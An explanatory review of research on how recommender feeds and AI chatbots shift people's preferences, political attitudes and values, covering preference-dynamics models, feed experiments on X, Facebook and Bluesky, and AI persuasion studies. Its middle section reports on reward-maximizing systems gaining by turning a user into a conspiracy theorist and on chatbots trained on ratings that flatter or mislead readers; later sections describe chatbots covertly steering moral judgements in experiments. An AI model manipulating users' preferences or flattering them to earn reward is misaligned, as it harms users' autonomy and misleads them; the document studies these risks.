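Biased assimilation has no mechanism that returns a person to their earlier preferences. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three findings from psychology into update rules, two of which can undo a drift. Its running example is Alice, who doesn't like sport but whose feed keeps showing it to her. The vector π represents her preferences and can now have any length, v represents the item, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the effect.

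*Mere exposure* is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In this model, each match changes π by γ(v − π), which closes a fraction γ of the gap between Alice and sport. At γ = 0.1, seven matches close about half of it. Under biased assimilation, the same matches would have made her dislike sport more. A feed can therefore win over people who start out hostile under mere exposure, but not under biased assimilation.

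*Operant conditioning* means doing more of what has turned out well. Alice compares each rating with a weighted average of her earlier ones, in which recent ratings count most. Her preferences move toward an item she rates above that average and toward the opposite of one she rates below it. The paper's printed formula reverses this comparison, though its text is clear. If a recommender keeps showing her whatever she seems to like best, her enthusiasm grows until her expectations catch up. Then one slight disappointment starts a decline that ends in boredom, and eventually something else interests her. Her preferences therefore keep changing direction, but Curmei and colleagues knew of no psychological evidence for such swings and suggest the formula may be at fault.

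*Hedonic adaptation* is the tendency of pleasure or displeasure to fade back to a usual level. Whatever the system shows Alice, adaptation moves her preferences π by γ(π̄ − π), where π̄ is a fixed baseline. On its own, this erases any drift. Combined with mere exposure, it leaves her preferences somewhere between her baseline and the item. In some simulations, Curmei and colleagues set the strength of mere exposure at 0.1 and of adaptation (γ) at 0.01. At these strengths, if the system showed only sport, Alice would end up 91% of the way from her baseline to liking it fully. If the sport then stopped, half of that shift would be gone after 69 rounds.

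In these simulations, both effects act once per recommendation. Adaptation seems more likely to take calendar time, like getting over a disappointment, which would make the number of recommendations per day matter a great deal. Suppose each sports clip closes 1% of the gap between Alice's preferences and sport, and each night closes 1% of the gap back to her baseline. With one clip a day, she settles about halfway. With a hundred a day, she settles 98% of the way to sport. Her psychology and the content are the same in both cases, but the hundred clips shift her preferences faster than adaptation can bring them back, and the worry is that the same could happen to whole societies.

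Users can also resist deliberately. In the simulations in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), users check every eight steps how far their opinion has drifted from their original view, and click less if it has drifted too far. Users who keep clicking at a fixed rate drift further. Those who check can still drift between checks, because they adjust their clicking only after each one. A faster feed would cause more drift between checks, unless people also checked more often.

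Another possibility is that people mostly ignore what they disagree with. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026) models a recommendation as having less influence the further it is from what the person already believes. If so, a single extreme video would have little effect, and a system could change someone's beliefs a lot only in small steps.

### Why a system might gain from moving people

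A recommender can shift users' preferences without being designed to. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a recommender that treats preferences as fixed, even though each recommendation moves them toward the recommended item. It splits its recommendations between unfamiliar items (exploration) and items that have done well so far (exploitation). The more it exploits, the more it can polarize its users.

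Other recommenders score better on their own measures when they keep users' preferences changing. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that shows users only items in the direction their preferences have just moved. When the simulated users were subject to the mere-exposure effect, it beat the standard method on both engagement and the diversity of what they watched, by leading them from one taste to the next. A platform that tracked only those two measures would count this as an improvement.

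*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the most general account of when a system can get more reward by influencing people's preferences. It starts with a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a machine that learns from rewards. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A good policy produces a large total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon.

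Their *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers whatever affects how the person judges things, including preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can change θ as well as the outside world. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same action can be worth 100 to a person in one cognitive state and −100 in another. A policy *influences* the person if θ follows a different course, on average, from the baseline, which is the course it would have followed if the system had done nothing.

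In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob a conspiracy video or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob values being left alone at 10 and a conspiracy video at −100. One video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further video at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, roughly as a recommender trained on clicks does. Over H steps, leaving him alone gives a total of 10H. Showing him a video every time gives −100 on the first step and 100 on each of the remaining H − 1 steps, for a total of 100H − 200. Over two steps, leaving him alone gives a higher total than influencing him, 20 compared with 0. Over three steps or more, influencing him gives the higher total. The totals are 100 and 30 at three steps, and 800 and 100 at ten.

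A stronger initial objection would only delay this. If natural Bob rated the first video at −10,000, influence would become worthwhile for the system at 113 steps, which could be an afternoon on a short-video app. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for two reward functions and a change the person cannot undo. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best the system could achieve without it, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile, because the continuing gain eventually exceeds the one-time loss.

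This seems to favour *myopic* optimization, in which the system considers only the immediate reward. With a horizon of one step, the system would leave natural Bob alone, and shorter horizons in general rule out influence that takes many steps. But a myopic system also doesn't account for later harm. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait wins more engagement at first and then leaves users disillusioned with everything the system recommends. A myopic system serves the clickbait anyway. A longer horizon avoids this, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

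### Whose preferences should count?

Another remedy is to judge everything by the preferences the person had at the start, so that the system gets no reward for changing them. This works if the system starts with Bob in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will show him conspiracy videos forever. If he recovers, it will turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, because it is still optimizing for his initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob for his preferences again every so often may not help, since by then he would tell the system to continue.

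Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can also change them. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system serving that ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps encouraging him even after he comes to hate the life.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and each goes wrong in at least one of their examples:

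| Objective | Whose preferences count | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The preferences the person ends up with, applied to everything that happened before | Influences Bob even with a single step |
| Initial reward | The preferences the person started with | Keeps an already influenced Bob as he is, and makes Derek a poet |
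| Natural shifts reward | The preferences the person would have had without the system | Makes Derek a poet, and gives no credit for helping people improve beyond where they were heading |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, but the system may not alter their natural course | Mostly does nothing, and rules out helpful influence such as good therapy |
| Myopic reward | Current preferences, for the next step only | Serves clickbait |
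| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer may choose badly, and even a reasonable choice can make Derek a poet |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Often does nothing, because some possible version of the person objects |

Several of these objectives resemble current practice. Developers often train chatbots on judgements people make after reading the answers, which is close to the final-reward objective. A chatbot trained this way can earn a high rating by being right, but also by flattering or misleading the reader.

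The paper also gives a more basic argument that no formula of this kind can work everywhere. In its example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's numbers are the same, so any objective that uses only the numbers has to treat the two alike. Yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. The cases differ in what exercise and conspiracy theories do to a person, which the reward functions don't include.

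How much this proves depends on what counts as failure. ParetoUD's inaction is a success if a machine should never change a person without the agreement of every version of that person. But that standard would also rule out much good teaching, which changes pupils in ways they might have resisted at first. Designers could give the system more information, such as how Bob came to change his mind or whether he wanted to become a person who believes such things. The paper acknowledges that this might help, but somebody would still have to decide which kinds of change are legitimate. Real-time reward assumes that a rating of 100 from one Bob can cancel a rating of −100 from the other, and philosophers dispute whether such comparisons make sense.

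### Which numbers come from real people?

Most of the numbers so far are assumptions. Dean and Morgenstern used no human data, and the values of η in the examples above are only illustrations. The payoffs for Bob and Diana are invented values that seemed plausible to their authors. Curmei and colleagues chose the strengths in their simulations and didn't test the results on a real platform.

Measurements collected from earlier laboratory studies suggest that repetition can make people like something more or like it less. In one study, people rated the shape of a fictitious product about 0.2 points higher on a 7-point scale for each extra time they saw it, but only 0.03 points higher when something drew attention to its unfamiliarity. In others, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it, and happiness with a sticker fell by 4.5 points in three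 days. None of these studies followed anyone for months.

Large experiments on platforms test more directly whether recommendations change preferences. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) compared about two million users of an Indian video platform who received randomly chosen posts with six million who kept the usual algorithm. In a model fitted to these data, a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts, meaning abusive political posts about minorities, reduces the sharing of such posts by only 0.16%. That suggests people share mostly according to tastes they already have. However, the model treats those tastes as fixed, so it can't show whether they would drift. A survey after the experiment provides better evidence on drift. It found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups and could rule out changes as small as 5 percentage points.

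A month may have been too short to reveal a slow drift. Even the users with the most toxic feeds saw only about 19 toxic posts that month instead of 38. If each post acted with η = 0.01 on someone who started at 60°, the person's liking would end at 0.57 instead of 0.64, on a scale from −1 to 1. A survey could easily miss a difference that small. Kalra's result is strong evidence against large, rapid shifts from this kind of content, but much weaker evidence against small shifts that build up over years.

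Achitouv, Chavalarias and Fournier-S'niehotta (2026), in *D-MODD*, fitted a model of drift directly to people's behaviour. They placed almost 700,000 Twitter users on a scale of views about climate change, based on whom each user retweeted during 2022, and tracked how the positions moved from week to week. Users tended to drift away from the midpoint and toward one of two positions, one for each camp, much as a person at 90° in Dean and Morgenstern's model tips one way or the other. Those who strayed from their camp's usual position tended to return to it. This looks like hedonic adaptation, except that the baseline is a group's rather than an individual's. But the drift combines the effects of friends, news and the feed, and the study had no control group to separate them. The positions are also inferred from retweets, which can change when people's opinions haven't.

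*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) used donated TikTok viewing histories and found that users like change and that their interests never converge. The opposite happens when a system shows the same item forever. The TikTok result may only mean that real feeds vary what they show, in which case biased assimilation could still operate from one video to the next.

Simulated users can't settle how recommendations change people's preferences. In *SimUSER* (2025), fifty language-model agents that were shown only action and horror films began to rate those genres higher, especially after more than twenty pages of recommendations. The agents may have picked up this pattern from human writing, and they may not change at the same rate as people.

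Another problem with estimates from real platforms is that a system's knowledge of a person can change while the person stays the same. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by almost 15% among those who received the promotion, and overall use stayed higher for weeks after it ended. Someone fitting a drift model to these records could conclude that the clips had changed people's tastes, even if only the system's knowledge of them had changed.

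Luo and colleagues suggest instead that many of these viewers already liked celebrity videos, but the system had rarely shown them any and so had not detected the preference. On this account, the promotion revealed the preference, and the system then recommended more of these videos. To distinguish this from a real change in preferences, researchers need to ask people what they like before and after changing their feeds, and compare their answers with those of people whose feeds they left alone.

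## How fast feed algorithms move political attitudes

In Kalra's experiment, a month of randomly chosen posts had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Three experiments on American social media users found small effects. Each measured *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Researchers usually measure this with a *feeling thermometer*, on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

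### A week with fewer hostile posts, or more

The seven-day experiment on X mentioned at the start took place in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to check the political posts in each participant's feed for eight features, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. A browser extension did not change anyone's feed for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added extra ones for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. About three-quarters of participants said afterwards that they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience.

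The 1,256 people who completed the experiment took a final survey the day after it ended. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 points warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who had seen more rated it 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). The true effects could therefore be close to zero or about twice the estimates. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

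Participants saw about 158 posts a day, roughly 17 of them hostile. The first treatment removed about 15 hostile posts a day (nine-tenths of them), while the second added about four. If attitudes moved in proportion to the number of hostile posts, the first effect should have been almost four times the second. Adding a few hostile posts may have as much effect as removing many, or the estimates may be too imprecise to show the difference.

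### How two points became three years

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the experiment, keeps the comparison with three years of national change. The comparison comes from dividing the 2.1-point effect by the average yearly rise in partisan animosity, which the paper's figures imply is about 0.7 points.

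Other sources use different yearly rates. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) puts the rise at 0.6 points a year over four decades. The LessWrong post *Does diverse news decrease polarization* discusses an earlier experiment in which Levy got Facebook users to follow news outlets from the other side. The post uses a rise of 10 points in 20 years, or 0.5 a year. Depending on the rate, the same 2.1 points equals 3.0, 3.5 or 4.2 years of that rise. The uncertainty in the effect itself matters more, since at 0.7 points a year the confidence interval runs from about eleven weeks to almost six years.

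Chenyan Jia, who co-authored the experiment, used the comparison in Scientific American to explain why a difference of two or three degrees might matter. But the yearly rise is so small that almost any measurable effect will equal several months or years of it. A two-point shift is small compared with the partisan gap in the sample that Stray and colleagues studied, where people rated their own party an average of about 40 points above the other, with a standard deviation of 35 points.

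The conversion also leaves out how long the change lasts. When average feelings cooled by two points between, say, 2010 and 2013, they stayed cooler and kept cooling. Piccardi and colleagues measured their two-point change one day after the treatment stopped and did not check again. The historical figure also includes cohort replacement and is what remains after many opposing influences have cancelled out. A week of bad news might move many individuals by two points without moving the long-run average. So the experiment shows that a feed can produce a shift as large as three years of national change, but not that it can produce three years of lasting national change in a week.

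### Switching the algorithm on and off

Piccardi and colleagues designed their own ranking to make feeds more or less hostile than usual, while *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the one X actually used. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. Some people in each group were assigned to the other feed, so the study could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

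Switching on the algorithmic feed moved several political views to the right. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Of those who switched, 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed. People who switched also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasize, such as inflation, immigration and crime. On an index combining all these questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 6 percentage points on an evenly split question. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the shift.

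Switching the algorithm off changed the same index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. That group was three times as large, so a small sample can't explain the lack of effect. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. The algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. Some people who switched it on began following conservative activists. If they later went back to the chronological feed, they would still see those activists' posts.

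To check this, the researchers used a second browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from both of a participant's feeds, including the one the participant wasn't using. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. The size of this difference is uncertain because only a few hundred participants ran the extension, but it shows how a temporary setting can lastingly change what a person sees.

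The experiment does not show that the attitudes last, because nobody in it switched the algorithm on and then off again. Those who switched it off were a different group, many of whom had probably used it for years. People who start on the chronological feed have chosen to leave X's default, and they tend to be older and more educated. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues accept that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one. A better test would switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, and keep surveying them.

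The asymmetry may explain some puzzling earlier results. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested several changes to users' feeds: replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, removing reshared posts, showing less from like-minded sources and removing political advertisements. None had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes, even though the chronological feed substantially changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms. Philine Widmer, one of Gauthier's co-authors, pointed out in PsyPost's *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right* that earlier work had only tried switching the algorithm off, for people who might have used it for years. On this reading, the Meta experiments could not have detected any effect the algorithm had already had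 on users' attitudes.

Experiments that had people leave Facebook altogether offer some support for Gauthier's explanation. If it is right, leaving should have more effect than changing the feed, because leaving also removes the posts of every account a person follows. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Deactivating it before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. None of this proves that switching on Facebook's algorithm would have changed anyone's political attitudes in 2020. X in 2023 had a different owner and different users from Facebook, and its algorithm may have favoured different content.

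Surveys of individuals could also miss changes in how groups relate to each other. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) examined a debate as a whole and found that a chronological feed consistently made the opposing camps less segregated. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching users to a chronological feed did not change their individual polarization. Both results can be true, since people may encounter the other side more often without liking it any better.

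### Why months did not do more than a week

Several months of altered ranking might warm people much more than the two points seen after one week. Stray and colleagues ran the longest test so far, from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. Participants saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Two of these reordered posts to favour qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one also ranked insults and outrage lower. The other three added posts that challenged political stereotypes, posts that both parties' supporters would probably value, or items from reliable news outlets.

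Taken together, the five alternative feeds reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, though this change alone narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The feed that also demoted outrage and the feed that added news had the largest effects, each reducing the index by a little over 0.04 standard deviations.

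The study lasted six months, but the effects it measured reflect a shorter period of using the alternative feeds. Those feeds started between early September and late October, so people had used them for three or four months by the last survey in mid-January. The reported effect averages that survey with one taken around election day, when some participants had used their new feeds for only about four weeks.

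A straight line drawn through the earlier result would still predict something far larger. At 2.1 points a week, people would have warmed by 30 to 40 points by January, almost enough to close the whole gap between the parties. The actual change was 1.5 points. The two experiments differed in several ways that could account for part of this:

| | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
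| Feeds altered | X, in a desktop browser | Facebook, Reddit and X, in a desktop browser |
| Average time on those feeds | 44 minutes a day | About 8.5 minutes a day |
| Participants' usual content | At least 5% political | No minimum |
| Main change | About 91% fewer hostile posts, or 23% more | Five different changes, averaged |
| Time treated before the surveys | One week | About one to two months, then three to four |
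| What the points measure | Warmth toward the other party | Gap in warmth between the two parties |

Stray and colleagues could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. The effects of 2.1 and 1.5 are also less alike than they look, because roughly half of the 1.5 seems to come from people feeling less warmly toward their own party, which Piccardi and colleagues' measure would not have counted. Both estimates are imprecise enough that the true effects could be the same size.

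But even a weak treatment should add up over several months if nothing counteracts it. The effect may fade almost as fast as it builds, like the hedonic adaptation in the models above. Suppose the altered feed warms people toward the other party by 0.45 points a day, and 15% of their accumulated gain disappears each night. They would be 2.0 points warmer after a week, 3.0 after a month, and still 3.0 after four months. If the daily push were only a fifth as strong, in line with the difference in minutes, they would never gain more than 0.6 points. These rates are invented, but they show how attitudes can move quickly at first and still change little overall.

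The effect might also level off because a feed quickly moves the few people who are open to persuasion, after which nobody is left to persuade. Those people might keep their new attitudes after returning to the normal feed, whereas an effect that fades each night would shrink by half within about four days. Neither experiment surveyed people after a long enough break to distinguish between these explanations.

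Stray and colleagues believe they measured a stable level, because industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. But that experience mostly concerns how people use a platform, and feelings about political parties may adjust at a different pace. The researchers also report one effect across both surveys instead of tracing its growth from one to the next. Slow growth from a very low start is therefore still possible, but the results rule out the two points a week that the shorter experiment might suggest.

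Feeds could shift attitudes by more than 1.5 points. The experiment changed participants' feeds, but their friends, favourite commentators and elected politicians carried on as before. If a platform changed everyone's feed at once, calmer users might post less hostile material, and people who post for an audience might adapt to what the new ranking rewarded. Stray and colleagues expect these effects to make the shift larger. An algorithm that promoted hostility could spread it in the same way, and experiments on scattered volunteers would not detect this spread.

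### Speed, persistence and reversal

These experiments suggest that feed algorithms shift attitudes quickly at first, but only slightly. Whether that counts as fast change depends on the period. A shift of 1.5 points within four months is about seven times the historical rate of 0.6 points a year. If the shift then stops, the national trend matches it in two and a half years, and after a decade the feed has contributed a quarter as much as the trend. An algorithm by itself would have to keep shifting attitudes after the first few weeks, or continually shift new ones, to change them faster than cultural feedback can respond.

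There is much less evidence on whether these effects last. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after treatment, Gauthier and colleagues at the end of it, and Stray and colleagues while it continued. Stray and colleagues call their effect sustainable, meaning that a platform could keep the new ranking running indefinitely. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw fewer hostile posts still felt warmer toward the other party the next day. They had also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but a survey afterwards found no difference in their emotions. The best evidence on longer persistence is indirect and comes from the accounts that Gauthier's participants had begun to follow.

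Removing X's algorithm did not undo whatever it had done to long-term users, but changing the ranking to push the other way did have an effect. Seeing fewer hostile posts made people warmer, and seeing more made them colder. Changing the ranking also had little effect on how much people used the platforms. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, they spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 20 seconds a day more on X. A feed's influence may therefore be correctable, but going back to the old settings might not be enough. Somebody would have to notice the shift, know which content had caused it and control the ranking.

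Outside researchers rarely control the feeds they study, and platforms can change their algorithms without telling anyone, even during an experiment. Brady and colleagues avoided this by building three feeds on Bluesky, an open social network, and assigning 2,000 users to them for eight weeks during the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), users saw less contentious material on a chronological feed and on one that diversified what they saw than on one designed to maximize engagement.

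None of the three experiments on attitudes tested whether a feed changes people's values. Piccardi and colleagues asked about personal values before their experiment but not in the survey at the end. Stray and colleagues found that trust in people generally rose slightly, by 1.7 points out of 100. Such trust is broader than a view of one party, but it is still not a value. Gauthier and colleagues came closest, with a question about priorities that resembles Inglehart's. Seven weeks of posts about inflation and crime may change people's answers only temporarily, as high inflation itself did in Inglehart's surveys. Participants' party identification, which is usually more stable, did not change, as one would expect if most adults have settled dispositions.

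## How fast conversations with AI move attitudes and values

People often consult a chatbot while still making up their minds, when even a brief influence can affect what they do. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether such a conversation changes people's values by asking 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas. In one, someone has to choose between taking a better-paid job in another city and staying in a city their partner likes.

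Participants handled the first and third dilemmas alone. For the second, 150 of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending a decision, and the instructions named no values. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed text about the dilemma that the researchers had compiled from the same three models' answers.

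### A shift that lasted minutes

After each dilemma, participants filled in a third of a standard values questionnaire. It consists of 57 short portraits of people, and respondents rate how much each one is like them, from 1 to 6. The answers combine into four broad values: openness to change (O), self-enhancement (E), which includes achievement and power, conservation (C), which includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence (T), which means concern for others. Somebody who answers 5 to everything has the same priorities as somebody who answers 3 to everything, so Rahman and colleagues first subtracted each person's average rating. They then calculated

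personal focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (5C + 5T)/10

Each value's weight is the number of portraits that measure it. A positive score means that personal interests matter more to a person than social ones.

All the groups started slightly below zero, and the people who talked with a model then moved above it. Compared with the control group, their scores rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. The standard deviation of the starting scores was 0.84, so these effects equal 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations. The change came mostly from participants giving more weight to self-enhancement, and their reported concern for others hardly fell.

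By the end of the third dilemma, which took people about six minutes, no clear difference from the control group remained. About a third of the gap closed because the control group drifted toward personal focus. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, so some of the original shift may have come from the extra time spent thinking.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's *value priorities* moved, meaning the weight they gave to different values while making one judgement. A lasting change of values would mean that someone who used to put loyalty before achievement now does the opposite, and still does so months later when deciding about something unrelated. People's ordering of values usually changes over years, but it can change sooner. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, done without AI, whose effects on reported values researchers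 could still detect four weeks later. Nothing in their own experiment suggests that a chatbot had a lasting effect like this.

A temporary shift in values can have permanent results. If talking to a chatbot changes someone's priorities on the evening they must answer a job offer, they may accept it and still be living in another city long after their priorities have returned to normal.

### Influence without persuasion

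The models in that experiment had no instructions to favour either side. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased an assistant that suggested how to continue a sentence. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether schools should use standardised tests. A survey after the task showed that the attitudes of people who had used the assistant had moved toward its position.

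Most participants did not notice the influence. Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias before or after they wrote, and "nothing helped". Interactive suggestions moved attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. This may be because people infer what they believe partly from what they have written. If so, a warning about the assistant may come too late for someone who now regards the argument as their own. The survey followed a single task, so it does not show how long the new attitudes lasted.

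A chatbot can influence opinions even when its answers are accurate and nobody has tried to bias it. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, studied summaries of historical events. Models pick up leanings from their training data that affect how they frame a story. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell called the effects modest but thought they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. Whether they do depends on how much of each effect lasts until the next conversation.

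### Moral judgements two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, looked for effects after two weeks. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler and a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and, without saying so, tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. The other four were about neutral subjects, such as cats and dogs.

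Of the 47 people who returned, 26 had at some point given a rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. The average ratings were:

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects persisted and grew. However, the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way without persuasion when people answer a second time. The researchers therefore compared discussed acts with undiscussed ones that had started on the same side of the midpoint. In the first session only the discussed acts moved, which is good evidence of an immediate effect.

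Over the following two weeks, ratings of the discussed acts held steady, but ratings of undiscussed acts that had started above 5 fell significantly. The undiscussed acts are the baseline, so the induced shift toward leniency was shrinking even though ratings of the discussed acts stayed low.

The change was also narrower than the paper's title suggests. An opinion about one manager's favouritism is an attitude, in the sense used here, and a person can soften it without caring less about fairness. Participants' views on how severely to punish the offenders changed only weakly and inconsistently. A better test of whether values changed would ask about new cases that involve the same principles.

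### Persuasion after one month and after ten

*Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provided the first widely noticed evidence of lasting influence. People described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a model argued against it using facts. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and remained that much lower two months later. Costello and other colleagues have since shown that models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

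Effects on ordinary political opinions fade faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models that tried to persuade them. The conversations averaged nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, about 40% more than reading a message GPT-4o had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

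Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, waited much longer. They matched newer models against ordinary people, professional canvassers and champion debaters, who could win bonuses for changing minds on British policy. The models beat every group. Five to ten months later, the researchers surveyed about two-thirds of the people again:

| Persuader | Just after the conversation | 5–10 months later |
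|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained. The models had also persuaded people to donate more of a £1 bonus to charity, but that effect was no longer detectable when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later.

These results do not fit a constant rate of fading. If opinions kept 40% of the shift each month, they would keep about 0.01% after ten months. Perhaps most of the change fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. This is a guess, because the two studies used different models and issues. The lasting part matters most for whether AI can move a society's views over years.

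The AI's advantage over humans came largely from how fast it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Because the restriction changed both length and speed, it is unclear which mattered more. But long, rapid replies may leave people less time to think of objections, which are the first and quickest check on a mistaken change of mind.

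### A month of daily conversations

A single conversation reveals little about the effects of regular use. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 770 Italians who discussed the same topic with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, participants reported how far their opinions had changed. This is useful for studying how influence develops, but every participant talked with a model, so the study can't show how their opinions would have changed without one. The 770 are also fewer than a third of the people who signed up.

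*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared repeated use of an AI with a single conversation. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final survey a month later. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings so that some versions behaved like a friend, with jokes, expressions of feeling and personal disclosures, while others were cold and formal.

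People at first rated the friendly versions as more engaging by 11 points out of 100, but this advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Attachment grew instead. Participants' ratings of how sad they felt that the week's conversations had ended rose by about 2 points a week on average across all versions, and faster for the friendly ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI. The friendly versions also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, although four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social health.

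*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift in preferences over a similar period. In a study done with OpenAI, 981 people talked with an AI for five minutes a day for 28 days. Their preferences for discussing personal matters moved toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. In two shorter experiments, participants said whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and the researchers then assigned them a partner at random. Those who got the AI became more willing to choose one next time, even if they had asked for a human.

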